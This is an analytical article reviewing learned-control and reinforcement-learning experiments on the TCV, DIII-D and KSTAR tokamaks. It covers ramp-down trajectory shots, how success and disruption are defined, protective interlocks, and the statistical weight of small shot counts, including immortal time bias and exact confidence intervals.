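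The equations supplied much of the structure, so 311 past ramp-downs were enough for training. Only five of these came from the high-pressure, high-density plasmas that the team wanted to shut down, and all five were incomplete. On 131 other ramp-downs, most predictions were off by tens of per cent or less, but the worst 5% included large errors.

The model could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on one graphics processor. Reinforcement learning then searched for a plan that set the plasma current, elongation, minor radius and beam power over time. The score penalised a plan for the time it took, for the current and energy remaining in the plasma, and for any limit that the plasma had more than a 5% chance of breaking. A "hard" limit, such as a Greenwald fraction of 1, carried fifty times the penalty of a "soft" one. The limit on vertical growth rate was soft, even in the plans for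 the last four shots.

To run a plan, the team converted it into coil currents with TCV's usual shot-preparation software and entered the beam power into SAMONE, the machine's supervisory layer. The paper reports no case in which SAMONE changed a plan.

*Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (Wang, So and colleagues, 2024) argued earlier for this approach, using simulations of SPARC, a tokamak under construction in Massachusetts. Engineers can check a fixed plan in detailed simulators before using it, whereas a learned controller generally needs trial and error on the real machine. The TCV experiment supports this only in part, because its plans also needed some trial and error.

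### The shots in order

| Shot | Purpose | End |
|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 | Baselines without a learned plan, from 140 kA | Disruption at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 81635 | First learned plan | Reached the goal of 40 kA and 0.5 kJ, then disrupted |
| 81741, 81745 | Debugging of a software fault | No individual account |
| 81751 | Learned plan with the fault fixed | Vertical displacement event and disruption |
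| 81830 | Plan trained with errors in the inner gap | Low current and energy, then a late spike in current |
| 82875, 82876 | Retrained plans, from 140 kA | Below 40 kA, no disruption reported |
| 82877, 82878 | Extrapolation test, from 170 kA | Below 40 kA, no disruption reported |

In shot 81635, the plasma strayed from its planned radial position and shape. The team traced this to old software that used a term proportional to $1/I_p^2$ when preparing the radial position signal. Halving the current quadruples this term, so the fault was particularly bad for ramp-downs. Shot 81751 was the first with the fault properly fixed, and so the first clean test of a learned plan, but the plasma was lost.

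Once the training included errors in the inner gap like the one behind this loss, the search found a plan that reduced the plasma's minor radius less. This kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, where the surrounding metal helps hold it steady if it shifts outwards. In shot 82875, similar gap errors hardly changed the growth rate, although the plasma was more elongated and should have been harder to control. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the training helped, because the disturbances were nearly the same under both plans. However, it compares only two shots, and the team had also retrained the model between them.

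The team may have changed the limits as well. *Ramp-down Trajectory Optimization with Robustness to Physics Uncertainty with Reinforcement Learning*, a conference abstract that Wang, Pau and colleagues wrote before the experiment was complete, lists a limit on internal inductance but none on vertical growth rate. The full paper lists the growth rate instead. Internal inductance is only an indirect warning of vertical instability, so the switch would have been a sensible response to shot 81751, though neither text links the change to that shot.

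Retraining also made the ramp-downs faster. The baseline in shot 81101 lowered the beam power while holding the current steady, so that density could fall before the Greenwald fraction became dangerous. The first learned plans did much the same. By shot 82876, the search had produced a plan that lowered the current immediately without reaching the density limit. Retraining the model and the plan together took less than ten hours, which is fast enough to do between experimental days.

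For the last two shots, the team raised the starting current by about 20%, to 170 kA. TCV had no earlier ramp-down data for this scenario, so the team relied on the model and recorded the model's predictions beforehand. Shot 82878 mostly stayed within the predicted range. Shot 82877 lost some of its beam power and already had a tearing mode when the ramp-down began. The training included neither problem, but the plasma still ended without a disruption. That is encouraging, but two successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a plan that worked half the time would succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time.

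### Success without avoiding a disruption

The paper judges a ramp-down by the current and energy left when the plasma ends. The simulation study for SPARC explains that current is the usual measure because the forces on the machine and the danger from runaway electrons both grow with it. A disruption at very low current does little harm, so this is a reasonable way to judge a method intended for larger machines.

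The 40 kA goal is slightly lenient. The team based it on ITER, where a shot that starts at 15 million amperes counts as ending benignly if it ends at 3 million or less, one fifth of the starting current. A fifth of 170 kA is 34 kA, and a fifth of 140 kA is 28 kA.

Meeting the goal is also different from avoiding a disruption, and shot 81635 is an example. Wang says in *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants* (Chu, 2025) that "we call it a disruption when the plasma goes away at high energy". Shot 81635 did not disrupt under that definition, but the paper describes it as disrupting. The paper also describes the values in its plot of all the shots once as values at disruption and once as values at termination. A point on that plot shows how much current and energy remained, but not whether the plasma disrupted.

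At the very end of shot 81830's ramp-down, a low-level software problem caused the plasma current to spike. The team recorded the lowest current before the spike as the shot's final value because, they reasoned, future power-producing tokamaks will have protection against such incidents. This is fair to the plan, which did not cause the spike, but the recorded value depends on assuming an intervention that did not take place on TCV.

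These choices produce quite different success rates:

| What counts as success | All nine shots | Without the two debugging shots |
|---|---|---|
| Low current and energy | 6 of 9 | 6 of 7 |
| No disruption reported | 5 of 9 | 5 of 7 |

The second row assumes that both debugging shots disrupted, which the paper implies by reporting that 81751 "still" disrupted after the fix. Counting from 81830 gives five successes out of five, and the paper's introduction highlights this run after "a small number of initial trial shots". This fairly describes how the method performed in the end, but a laboratory adopting it should expect to need some trial shots of its own.

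Shorter accounts leave out more. The conference abstract reports a successful exit from the high-performance state and an end at low current. It doesn't mention a disruption, although the work must already have included shot 81635. Chu's article doesn't mention the lost shots either. Wang and colleagues made the paper's abstract more cautious between February and August 2025. The first version says the model's plans "successfully terminate the pulse" at the higher current, while the revised version claims only that the model can make small extrapolations. They may have made the change just to shorten the abstract.

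### Were there shots that never reached the ramp-down?

The caption limits the plot to shots "that reached the termination phase", the paper's name for the ramp-down, so the plot could omit plasmas that ended earlier. However, the main text describes the same plot as covering all nine shots in the experiment. The paper names nine shots with learned plans, so the simplest reading is that all of them reached the ramp-down.

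The shot numbers support this for the last day. The four shots from 82875 to 82878 are consecutive, so the team cannot have left out a failed attempt between them. The earlier numbers have gaps, which could be other groups' experiments or plasmas that ended too soon to test a plan. A team might not count a plasma lost in the flat-top as part of a ramp-down experiment. Leaving it out would be fair when judging the plan, which had not yet started, but would understate how often plasmas run so close to their limits are lost. Anyone with access to TCV's shot log could check what the missing shots were.

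### Checking the statistics

The team used the five high-performance ramp-downs in its database as controls, presumably including the two baselines. They applied the Mann-Whitney test, which pairs each of the seven new shots with each of the five controls and counts in how many of the 35 pairs the new shot did better. If the plans made no difference, all 792 ways of ranking the two groups would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of those rankings at least as favourable to the new shots as the one observed.

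The published p-values match exact one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement in the new shots. Assuming no ties, these p-values imply the number of pairs in which the new shot ended lower. The last column shows the two-sided p-values, which also allow for the possibility that the plans made things worse.

| Measure | New shots | Pairs where the new shot ended lower | Published p-value | Two-sided p-value |
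|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7, without debugging | 30 of 35 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| Current | 9, with debugging | 32 of 45 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Energy | 7, without debugging | 34 of 35 | 0.0025 | 0.0051 |
| Energy | 9, with debugging | 43 of 45 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |

The improvement in energy holds whether or not the two debugging shots are included, but the improvement in current holds only when they are excluded. Including them adds ten pairs. The debugging shots did better on current in only two of those pairs but better on energy in nine, so the p-value for energy falls slightly.

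Excluding these shots is defensible, because the team ran them to fix a fault unrelated to the learned plan. But the smaller group still includes shot 81635, which had the same fault and improves the result because it reached the goal. The team published both versions of the result, so readers can decide for themselves.

Even with the debugging shots excluded, shots using the new plans ended with more current than a control in five pairwise comparisons. Shot 81751 probably accounts for all five, since the other six shots reached low current. If so, it ended with more current than any of the controls. That shot is hard to reconcile with Wang's comment in Chu's article that the team did "much better across the board", although the later shots support the comment.

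The result for current is also fragile. One more lost pair would raise the two-sided p-value from 0.048 to 0.073, and two more would raise the published one-sided p-value to 0.053. Counting the late spike in shot 81830 would therefore remove the significance if the spike carried the current above the final values of two control shots.

The paper's main text defines the control group as shots with a normalised pressure $\beta_N$ above 2, but the caption to the statistics gives a cut-off of 1.5. All four p-values are consistent with a group of exactly five shots, so the discrepancy does not seem to have affected the calculation. However, anyone rebuilding the group from TCV's database with the 1.5 cut-off could include other shots.

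A larger concern is that all five controls were incomplete ramp-downs, so any plan that completed the ramp-down would beat them. They were apparently the only examples available, and the team did not pick weak ones from a larger set. However, the software fault was old and may have affected some of the controls too. If so, part of the later improvement came from fixing the fault rather than from the learned plans. Repeating the baseline plan after the fix would have separated the two effects.

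Wang and colleagues urge caution about the statistics because the samples are small and a tokamak's behaviour drifts over time, for example as the condition of its walls changes. They also note that the learned plans were fairly simple, and that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones. The results are therefore better evidence for the fast simulator than for using reinforcement learning to find plans with it.

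## How often did protection step in across all the papers?

The published papers are too incomplete to give a rate. They describe at least four shots in which a limit, a rule or a protective system changed or replaced what the learned software had commanded. Two of the four disrupted. No paper reports whether any shot switched to a fallback controller or fired a mitigation system.

The table has one row for each experiment with individually described shots. The learned part is a controller, a trajectory or an estimate passed to a conventional controller. A dash means "not reported", and a zero would mean "reported as none".

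| Machine | Experiment | Learned part | Shots attempted | Shots described | Disruptions | Clamps | Inhibits | Fallbacks | Supervisory shutdowns | Mitigation triggers | Stated cause of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV | Coil control, 2022 | Controller | – | At least 8 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| TCV | Coil control, 2023 | Controller | – | 4 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | Vertical instability |
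| TCV | Coil-current targets, 2026 | Controller | – | 4 | 1 | – | – | – | 1, as a test | – | Interlock switched off hardware |
| TCV | Ramp-downs, 2024 | Trajectory | 9 | 9 | 2 reported, 2 implied | – | – | – | – | – | Error in the inner gap (81751) |
| DIII-D | Tearing avoidance | Controller | – | 4 | 2 | 1 shot | – | – | – | – | Lower bound on beam power; loss of current control |
| DIII-D | Microwave heating against tearing | Trajectory or estimate | 8 | 8 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
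| DIII-D | Transport barriers | Controller | – | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| DIII-D | Alfvén eigenmodes | Estimate | – | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| DIII-D | Rotation profile | Controller | – | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| DIII-D | Rotation and temperature | Controller | – | 2 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| DIII-D | Microwave aiming | Estimate | – | 4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
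| DIII-D | Shape control, 2025 | Controller | – | 14 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| DIII-D | Shape control, 2026 | Controller | – | 2 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| KSTAR | Planned pressure and shape | Trajectory | – | 4 tests | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| KSTAR | Microwave aiming | Estimate | – | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| KSTAR | Density near the edge | Estimate | – | 2 | – | Routine | 1 shot | – | – | – | – |
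| KSTAR | Edge bursts | Controller | – | 1 | – | 1 shot | – | – | – | – | – |

The table has no zeros, and only two rows give the number of shots attempted. The rows count different things, so the table has no total. For example, the nine ramp-downs make up the whole experiment, while the four tearing-avoidance shots are those Seo and colleagues chose to discuss.

In both cases where an intervention came before a disruption, the intervention is the reported cause. No row records protection saving a plasma from a learned controller. This pattern probably arises because authors have to explain a lost plasma, and a clamp or an interlock may be part of the explanation, but they have little reason to mention a clamp that acted for a few milliseconds in a good shot. The KSTAR teams did mention harmless limits, but those limits were part of the controller's design or affected the result.

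The table excludes restrictions that were already part of a network's training. For the droplet experiment on TCV, Degrave and colleagues left the fast coil inside the vessel disconnected and disabled it in the simulator too, so the network learned to control the plasma without it. In DIII-D shot 193277, by contrast, the network's training had not included the lower bound on beam power.

### What a dash can hide

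Suppose that a protective system is armed, meaning able to act, in a fraction $a$ of $N$ shots. It acts in a fraction $f$ of the shots in which it is armed, and authors mention a fraction $r$ of those cases. The expected number of published interventions is then

$$N \times a \times f \times r .$$

Two sets of shots can produce the same number of published interventions even if the real numbers differ by a factor of ten. If a protection system is armed in half of 100 shots, acts in a fifth of those, and papers report one in ten of its interventions, readers can expect one published intervention, although ten took place. They can also expect one if the system is armed in all 100 shots, acts in 1% of them, and papers report every intervention.

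Software can also run during a shot without being armed. *Overview of the TCV digital real time plasma control system* (Galperti, Felici and colleagues, 2021) describes two main control computers that can run code in parallel on the same shot, although only one controls the shot. A protective program on the other computer could therefore detect a problem without being able to act on it.

An override can be hard to see even in the logs. DIII-D has a network that predicts bursts at the plasma's edge. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* reports that users can replace its prediction with a test signal to check how different parts of the software communicate. While the test signal is on, anyone who looked only at the final commands could mistake its effects for the network's.

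Some protection acts before the shot, so it never appears in a count. Degrave and colleagues ran every compiled network through an automatic benchmark to make sure it would meet TCV's timing limits. A network that was too slow would have failed before it could run on the tokamak. The paper doesn't report how many failed.

Interventions can be counted, at least for mitigation. *Use of the disruption mitigation valve in closed loop for routine protection* reports that a gas valve on JET mitigated 67 disruptions during the 2011–12 campaigns. The triggers were the strength of a locked mode and changes in the voltage around the ring. The abstract also separates out the disruptions in which the team intended to use the valve. The learned-control papers lack this information about when protection was armed.

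### What was armed on TCV?

TCV had a real-time supervisor before any of the learned-control shots in the table. Vu, Felici and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control*, tested it in shot 65566. It first grades each problem by danger, on a scale of five levels. It then chooses among five kinds of response:

- carry on as normal
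- try to recover the original plasma
- switch to a backup plan
- shut down softly
- mitigate a disruption

The last two are irreversible.

The user sets the danger thresholds that trigger each response and can change them from shot to shot. In one of the paper's examples, a tearing mode at the $q = 2$ surface can trigger any response up to mitigation, while a less dangerous mode at $q = 4/3$ can trigger only a recovery attempt. The user also has to assign specific tasks to each response before the shot. We therefore can't tell what the supervisor would have done just from knowing that it was installed.

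A count of shutdowns can miss a supervisor's earlier interventions, as it would for shot 65566. The team was using gas to push the plasma slowly towards its density limit, while the supervisor tracked how close the plasma was to an empirical disruption boundary. At the first threshold, the supervisor slowed the rise in gas and began to add beam power. At the second, it held the gas steady and requested maximum power. An armed shutdown would have cut off both at a third threshold, but the plasma disrupted before reaching it. A table would therefore record one disruption and no supervisory shutdowns for this shot, and a shot with no supervisor could have the same entry.

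The team had also set a rule to shut the plasma down once the beam had used 95% of its 1.3-megajoule energy allowance, but the beam never reached that threshold. Such a shutdown would have protected the beam system or kept it within its operating limits, and would not have indicated whether the plasma was stable.

This kind of supervision seems unlikely to have been routine. Galperti and colleagues call the supervisor "configurable". In an abstract with the same title, Manduchi and Rispoli (2021) give magnetic reconstruction, instability analysis and exhaust imaging as examples of programs that could run on every TCV shot, but they do not include the supervisor. Pesamosca, Felici and Vu (2024) report in *Overview of the TCV digital real-time plasma control system and its applications* that the upgraded control system included both supervision and disruption avoidance by 2024. This shows that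 both were available, but not that groups used them by default.

*Applications of a novel model-based real-time observer for electron density profile control* (2026) describes TCV shot 80525 as a disruption-avoidance experiment. The plasma came closest to the boundary at 1.15 seconds and then recovered as the beam power and gas increased. The use of a dedicated experiment suggests that not every TCV shot already had this protection. Some years earlier, Maraschek, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, described a similar situation across tokamaks, where the routine response to an approaching disruption was mostly to mitigate it once it had begun.

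Neither Degrave and colleagues nor Tracey and colleagues mention the supervisor. It probably would not have saved shot 77505 with the settings from 65566, because those settings acted on the beam and the gas, and cutting either would not have stopped a growing vertical oscillation. Wang and colleagues used the supervisor to deliver the planned beam power in the ramp-down experiment, but they don't say whether they also gave it thresholds for stepping in. A soft shutdown would have added little there, because the plasma was already shutting down.

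The supervisory layer that the team built for the experiment and TCV's disruption interlock both acted in learned-control shot 87970, so both were certainly armed. The interlock was part of TCV's older protection, so it was probably active in many other shots too. It may even have tripped in 77505 after the plasma was lost, when there would have been little reason to report it.

### What was armed on DIII-D and KSTAR?

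DIII-D also had its supervisory layer, the off-normal and fault response system, before the tearing-avoidance session. A 2018 paper by Eidietis and colleagues describes its use. Barr and colleagues reported rapid shutdowns after large tearing or locked modes in the 2019–20 campaign. Seo and colleagues mention neither the system nor these shutdowns.

In the unstable reference shot, 193273, a tearing mode appeared at 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted half a second later. A rapid shutdown triggered by such modes would have had time to start. The paper describes no shutdown, which suggests that this response was not armed in the session. But a shutdown may instead have begun and failed. Barr and colleagues found that most plasmas in the usual shape disrupted during such shutdowns with much of their current still flowing. The requested plasma current after 2.6 seconds would show whether the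 software had started to shut the plasma down.

The limits on commands were certainly active. The lower bound on beam power held in shot 193277, and less visible conflicts may have occurred in the same session. The conventional software had to deliver the beam power that the network requested and also keep the beams' torque low. If no combination of beams satisfied both requirements, the software could not fully meet at least one of them. Seo and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

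PACMAN, the framework for running learned models on DIII-D, has its own input checks and clamps. The PACMAN paper lists the tearing-avoidance controller among the experiments that used the framework, so some of these checks and clamps may have been active in that session. However, the paper describes the design as of late 2025, at least a year and a half after the session. Even that later version could not trigger mitigation by pellet injection, which the paper mentions only as a possible addition. Any such trigger would have had to come from other software, and the paper doesn't name the off-normal and fault response system.

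Partway through DIII-D shot 201382, Subbotin and colleagues switched off a safeguard, the separate loop for vertical position, and left their network to keep the plasma stable. Reporting this is more informative than not mentioning protection, because readers know which help the network did not have.

There is less evidence for KSTAR. The papers on its learned-control shots don't mention a shutdown system or gas or pellet injection for mitigation, so we can't tell whether such systems were armed, bypassed or untested. Columbia University's account of a disruption forecaster shows that KSTAR has run protective software, but not that it ran in these shots. The only protections known to have acted are the coil limits in shot 31873 and the density controller's built-in rules, including the brief hold on gas in shot 37650.

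### Which disruptions count against learned control?

Four of the described shots disrupted under a learned controller, each with a different stated cause:

- In TCV shot 77505, the network lost vertical control. This is the only one of the four that the authors attribute to the learned controller.
- In TCV shot 87970, the interlock switched off hardware during a planned ramp-down.
- In DIII-D shot 193277, the lower bound on beam power blocked the network's command.
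- In DIII-D shot 193282, the machine lost control of the plasma current, for reasons that the authors describe as not directly related to the network.

Among the learned-trajectory shots, 81751 disrupted, 81635 disrupted after reaching its goal, and the two debugging shots probably disrupted too. Wang and colleagues found a software fault in 81635 but don't say it caused the disruption.

The number of disruptions counted against learned control depends on how many of these explanations a reader accepts. The exclusions in the table below are cumulative.

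| Rule | Learned controllers | Learned trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Count every disruption | 4 | 2 reported, 2 implied |
| Exclude faults outside the learned software | 3 | 2 |
| Exclude disruptions that protection clearly caused | 2 | 2 |
| Exclude disruptions that the authors blame on protection | 1 | 2 |

The count for learned controllers falls from four to one on the same evidence. The count for trajectories depends more on the definition of failure, dropping from two to one if a disruption after reaching the goal counts as a success. All these figures are minimums because the papers leave out how some early runs ended, such as the TCV plasmas with radial instabilities in 2026.

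The third row seems the fairest measure of the networks themselves. It excludes shot 87970, where the interlock ended a plasma that was following its targets. It keeps shot 193277, because the plasma was already heading for an instability and nobody has shown that less heating would have prevented it. The second row is more useful to a laboratory deciding whether to install a learned controller, because the controller would have to run alongside the laboratory's existing limits and interlocks, and a bad interaction between them would end the plasma whichever part caused it.

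All of these rules are stricter about failures than successes. If a network isn't blamed for losing a plasma because of an outside fault, it should get less credit for keeping one with outside help. Conventional software provided such help in the KSTAR shots and the tearing-avoidance session, for example. A clamp could also have blocked a bad command in a shot that the paper reports only as a success. Checking for this would require plots of the requested and delivered commands for successful shots as well as failed ones.

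## How much can so few shots show?

The groups of shots are so small that they are consistent with almost any disruption rate, so agreeing on which disruptions count against learned controllers would not help much. Only the DIII-D tearing-avoidance session has a before-and-after comparison that might pass a standard significance test, and whether it does depends on which shots go into the "before" group.

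### Rates that fit the counts

Suppose that every shot in a group has the same probability $p$ of disrupting and that no shot affects the next one. The probability of exactly $x$ disruptions in $n$ shots is then

$$P(x) = \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x}.$$

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval runs between two values of $p$. At the upper limit, there is a 2.5% probability of seeing the number of disruptions the team saw or fewer. At the lower limit, there is a 2.5% probability of seeing that number or more. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

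In the 2023 TCV experiment, one of the four new shots disrupted. The upper limit solves

$$(1-p)^4 + 4p(1-p)^3 = 0.025,$$

which gives 81%. The lower limit solves $1-(1-p)^4 = 0.025$, which gives 0.6%. A controller that almost never disrupts and one that usually does could both have produced this result. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a range from −17% to 67%, so it isn't usable for groups this small.

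| Group | Disruptions | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TCV coil control, 2023 | 1 of 4 | 0.6% to 81% |
| TCV coil-current targets, 2026 | 1 of 4 | 0.6% to 81% |
| DIII-D tearing avoidance, described shots | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |
| The same session, if 193278 and 193279 were also learned-control plasmas | 2 of 6 | 4% to 78% |
| TCV ramp-downs, all nine | 4 of 9 | 14% to 79% |
| TCV ramp-downs from 81830 on | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
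| KSTAR, all four real-time shots | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |

The KSTAR row depends on the assumption that no disruption went unreported, and the row for all nine ramp-downs includes the two implied disruptions. Every row also depends on the shots being a fair sample, which is doubtful when the authors chose them.

The row for the last five ramp-downs favors the method because it starts just after the last lost shot. Any series that ends in successes contains such a run. The training change before shot 81830 gives a physical reason to start there, but the lost shot prompted that change.

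Assuming one fixed probability is also wrong for any team that learns between shots. Sonker and colleagues updated their statistical model after each of their eight shots, so the later shots should have had better odds. They reported two shots without a tearing mode among the first four and two among the last four. These counts show no improvement, but with so few shots they aren't evidence against learning.

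### How many clean shots would be enough?

When no shot disrupts, the calculation becomes much simpler. People usually quote a one-sided limit here, which puts the whole 5% on the upper side:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This "rule of three" is good for a few dozen shots or more but poor for five, where it gives 60% and the exact one-sided limit is 45%. (The 52% in the table is higher than 45% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit.)

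A team needs 59 shots without a disruption to show with 95% confidence that its disruption rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. If one shot disrupts, the team needs 93 shots in total to show that the rate is below 5%.

These numbers are large for a dedicated experiment but not for a tokamak's regular operation. Sonker and colleagues ran eight shots in a two-hour session, and at that pace even 59 shots would take about 15 hours of machine time. But 299 shots is only about a twelfth of a year's shots at TCV's 2024 pace. Routine use of a learned controller could produce that many fairly quickly, if someone recorded how every shot ended.

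### Before and after on DIII-D

Seo and colleagues do not give the totals in their text, but the shot numbers suggest them. If every number from 193266 to 193282 was a plasma in this session, and there were no others, ten of eleven plasmas disrupted before learned control was used and two of six disrupted with it.

Fisher's exact test takes the 17 shots and their 12 disruptions as given. If the controller made no difference, any six of the 17 could equally well have been the learned-control group. There are 12,376 ways to choose six, and in 342 of them the group contains two disruptions or fewer:

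$$p = \frac{330 + 12}{12376} \approx 0.028.$$

The two-sided value is the same because no result in the other direction is as unlikely. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

It is also fragile. If the two undescribed shots, 193278 and 193279, were not plasmas from this session, the p-value rises to 0.15.

The learned controller ran in the last six shots, but the test also assumes it could have run in any six. Anything that improved during the session would have favoured those shots. Sonker and colleagues note that one experiment may put impurities into the machine that affect later plasmas. Neighbouring shots therefore tend to resemble each other, so a block of good shots at the end is less surprising than the calculation implies.

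The risk threshold and the heating also varied between the six shots, so "two of six" is an average over several set-ups rather than the record of a single controller.

### Surviving until the handover

The way the two groups were formed is a more serious problem. Plasmas that developed a tearing mode before the network started are in the "before" group, so the learned-control group includes only plasmas that survived until the handover.

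Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. In a drug trial with the same flaw, patients who die while waiting for their first dose count as untreated. The treated group then includes only patients who survived the wait, so even a useless drug appears to save lives.

Measurements from DIII-D suggest how large the effect could be. In *The root cause of disruptive NTMs and paths to stable operation*, Bardoczi, Richner and colleagues (2024) studied 144 shots in the ITER baseline scenario, which Seo and colleagues also used. At each moment, they counted the shots still free of tearing modes and measured what fraction of them developed one in the next half-second. That fraction stayed roughly constant, as in radioactive decay, and the average survival time was about two seconds.

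Imagine 1,000 such plasmas under conventional control and 1,000 that a network takes over after one second. The network does nothing useful. Within three seconds, 777 of the conventional plasmas develop a tearing mode. Of the other thousand, 393 develop one before the handover and 607 reach it, and 383 of those develop one later. If the 393 early losses count as conventional, the results are

$$\frac{777+393}{1000+393} = 84\% \quad \text{without the network,} \qquad \frac{383}{607} = 63\% \quad \text{with it.}$$

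The useless network seems to have cut the rate by 21 percentage points. Readers cannot calculate the effect in the real session without the handover time and the number of early losses, but they can test how many early losses would overturn the result.

| Comparison | Conventional | Learned | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 shots | 10 of 11 | 2 of 6 | 0.028 |
| Without one early loss | 9 of 10 | 2 of 6 | 0.036 |
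| Without two early losses | 8 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 0.089 |
| Without five early losses | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.24 |
| Without the low-pressure reference | 10 of 10 | 2 of 6 | 0.008 |

Removing just two early losses makes the result statistically insignificant. With a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, that requires removing three. Seo and colleagues refer to these shots in the plural, so there were probably at least two.

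Leaving out shot 193266, as in the last row, instead strengthens the result for the network. There is a case for doing so because the shot survived at a lower pressure. None of these choices is unreasonable, yet the p-value ranges from 0.008 to 0.24 depending on which are made. The session is encouraging, but its p-value shouldn't carry much weight.

Researchers disagree about how the risk of instability changes during a shot. *Scenario optimization and instability monitoring to reach the Q=10 ITER mission* reports that 67% of the instabilities in this scenario came in the first 1.3 seconds of steady pressure, and concludes that a plasma that gets through this period will probably remain stable. Bardoczi and colleagues object to this kind of inference because more plasmas are still running early on, so more can become unstable then. Their objection seems right about the percentage. If the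 steady phase lasted 2.5 seconds, a constant risk with an average time to instability of two seconds would also put 67% of the instabilities in the first 1.3 seconds.

*The onset distribution of rotating m,n=2,1 tearing modes*, which covers more than 13,000 DIII-D shots, reports a nearly constant risk at medium and high edge safety factors but a rising one at low values, where the ITER baseline scenario lies. If the risk rises during a shot, the network had the harder part of it, and a comparison of whole shots may undervalue the network, though the early losses would still be in the wrong group.

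### Do control cycles add evidence?

Seo and colleagues count the many control cycles in each shot as extra evidence. For disruptions, this fails even if the cycles are independent.

The DIII-D shape controller of Subbotin and colleagues issued 12,000 commands in three seconds. Suppose that a plasma survives three seconds of this. By the rule of three, the probability of a disruption is below about 0.025% per cycle, which sounds excellent. But the next three-second shot also has 12,000 cycles, so its probability of disrupting could be as high as

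$$1 - (1 - 0.00025)^{12000} \approx 95\%.$$

That is the same limit we get from one surviving shot without counting cycles. A controller that ran ten times as fast would have ten times as many cycles and a per-cycle limit ten times lower, so the limit for the whole shot would still be 95%.

Cycles are more useful for questions about tearability or tracking error, but neighbouring cycles see almost the same plasma. If any two cycles in a shot have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ cycles give as much information about an average as

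$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, this number never exceeds ten, however many cycles there are.

The plasma's timescales lead to a similar conclusion. Bardoczi and colleagues found that the difference in rotation between two layers of the plasma, which they link to tearing modes, depends on its past values for about 100 milliseconds. The current inside the plasma takes about 600 milliseconds to settle. Three seconds therefore contain perhaps 30 separate samples of the rotation and five of the current. Seo and colleagues are partly right, since both counts are more than one, but both are far below thousands.

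Their argument would be stronger if it counted seconds instead of cycles. If the risk of a tearing mode is constant, $T$ seconds without one put the rate below about $3/T$ per second. The average survival time of two seconds corresponds to a rate of 0.5 per second, so a controller would need more than six seconds in total without a tearing mode to show a lower rate. Two long shots could provide that. The calculation requires the handover time for every shot. It also assumes that the shots differ only by chance, but a well-prepared plasma may survive for six seconds mostly because of its preparation.

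### What is the normal disruption rate?

Two disruptions in six shots would be a poor result in one scenario and a very good one in another. Sweeney, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical analysis of m/n = 2/1 locked and quasi-stationary modes*, found 5,783 disruptions in about 22,500 DIII-D shots from 2005 to 2014, a machine-wide rate of 26%. That rate is precise, with an exact interval only about one percentage point wide, but it is the wrong comparison because those shots include every kind of plasma that anyone wanted to study.

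The 26% also depends on how a disruption is defined. Sweeney and colleagues measured how long each plasma took to lose 60% of its flat-top current, divided that time by 0.6, and counted a disruption if the result was below 40 milliseconds. They set the threshold low to avoid false alarms. The count excludes plasmas with values between 40 and 200 milliseconds, which mostly disrupted during the ramp-down. But it includes 666 disruptions in the first second, before most learned controllers would have started, and some that operators caused on purpose by injecting gas or pellets.

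On DIII-D, the disruption rate varies widely with the scenario. *Scenario optimization and instability monitoring to reach the Q=10 ITER mission* reports no disruptions in 163 randomly chosen shots with an edge safety factor of at least 5, taken from a seven-year period. By the rule of three, the rate for such shots is below 2% with 95% confidence, so 20 of them without a disruption would be almost no evidence that a learned controller prevents disruptions. The tearing-avoidance session was at the other extreme, with an edge safety factor of about 3.

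A fair reference group for the tearing-avoidance session would have to match the pressure and the beams' torque as well as the edge safety factor. For a wider analysis, Bardoczi and colleagues collected 7,711 DIII-D H-mode shots with edge safety factors between 2 and 3.7, and only 697 of them (9%) developed the relevant tearing mode. The risk rose steeply with pressure and was highest when the inner layers of the plasma rotated at nearly the same speed.

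Tearing rates can't substitute for disruption rates. In Sweeney and colleagues' data, about a quarter of all shots had a rotating tearing mode at the $q = 2$ surface, but only about a fifth of those shots disrupted because of it, nearly always after the mode had locked.

*Plasma State Monitoring and Disruption Characterization using Multimodal VAEs* (2025) uses 1,629 TCV shots, of which 70.4% disrupted. Its team selected shots that either disrupted in the flat-top or ended normally, in order to train a model on both. The percentage therefore reflects that selection rather than TCV's overall disruption rate, and it would be a misleading baseline because almost any controller would look good by comparison.

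The last shot in that dataset's range is 81751, which Wang and colleagues report losing during the ramp-down. By their account it neither disrupted in the flat-top nor ended normally, so the two teams may divide the phases differently. Anyone combining rates from different papers would first have to check how each one defines the phases. The KSTAR papers on learned control give no disruption rate for similar shots under ordinary control.

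The clearest evidence of how much the disruption rate depends on the scenario comes from JET. A survey cited in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) found disruptions in about 3–4% of routine shots. An analysis of the 2011–12 shots, cited in *Disruption Avoidance via RF Current Condensation in Magnetic Islands* (2020), found that one cause, impurity build-up in the core, disrupted 4.6% of all shots but about 15% of those in H-mode. In JET's recent high-performance campaign, according to Wang and colleagues, raising the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the disruption rate from about 20% to about 50%.

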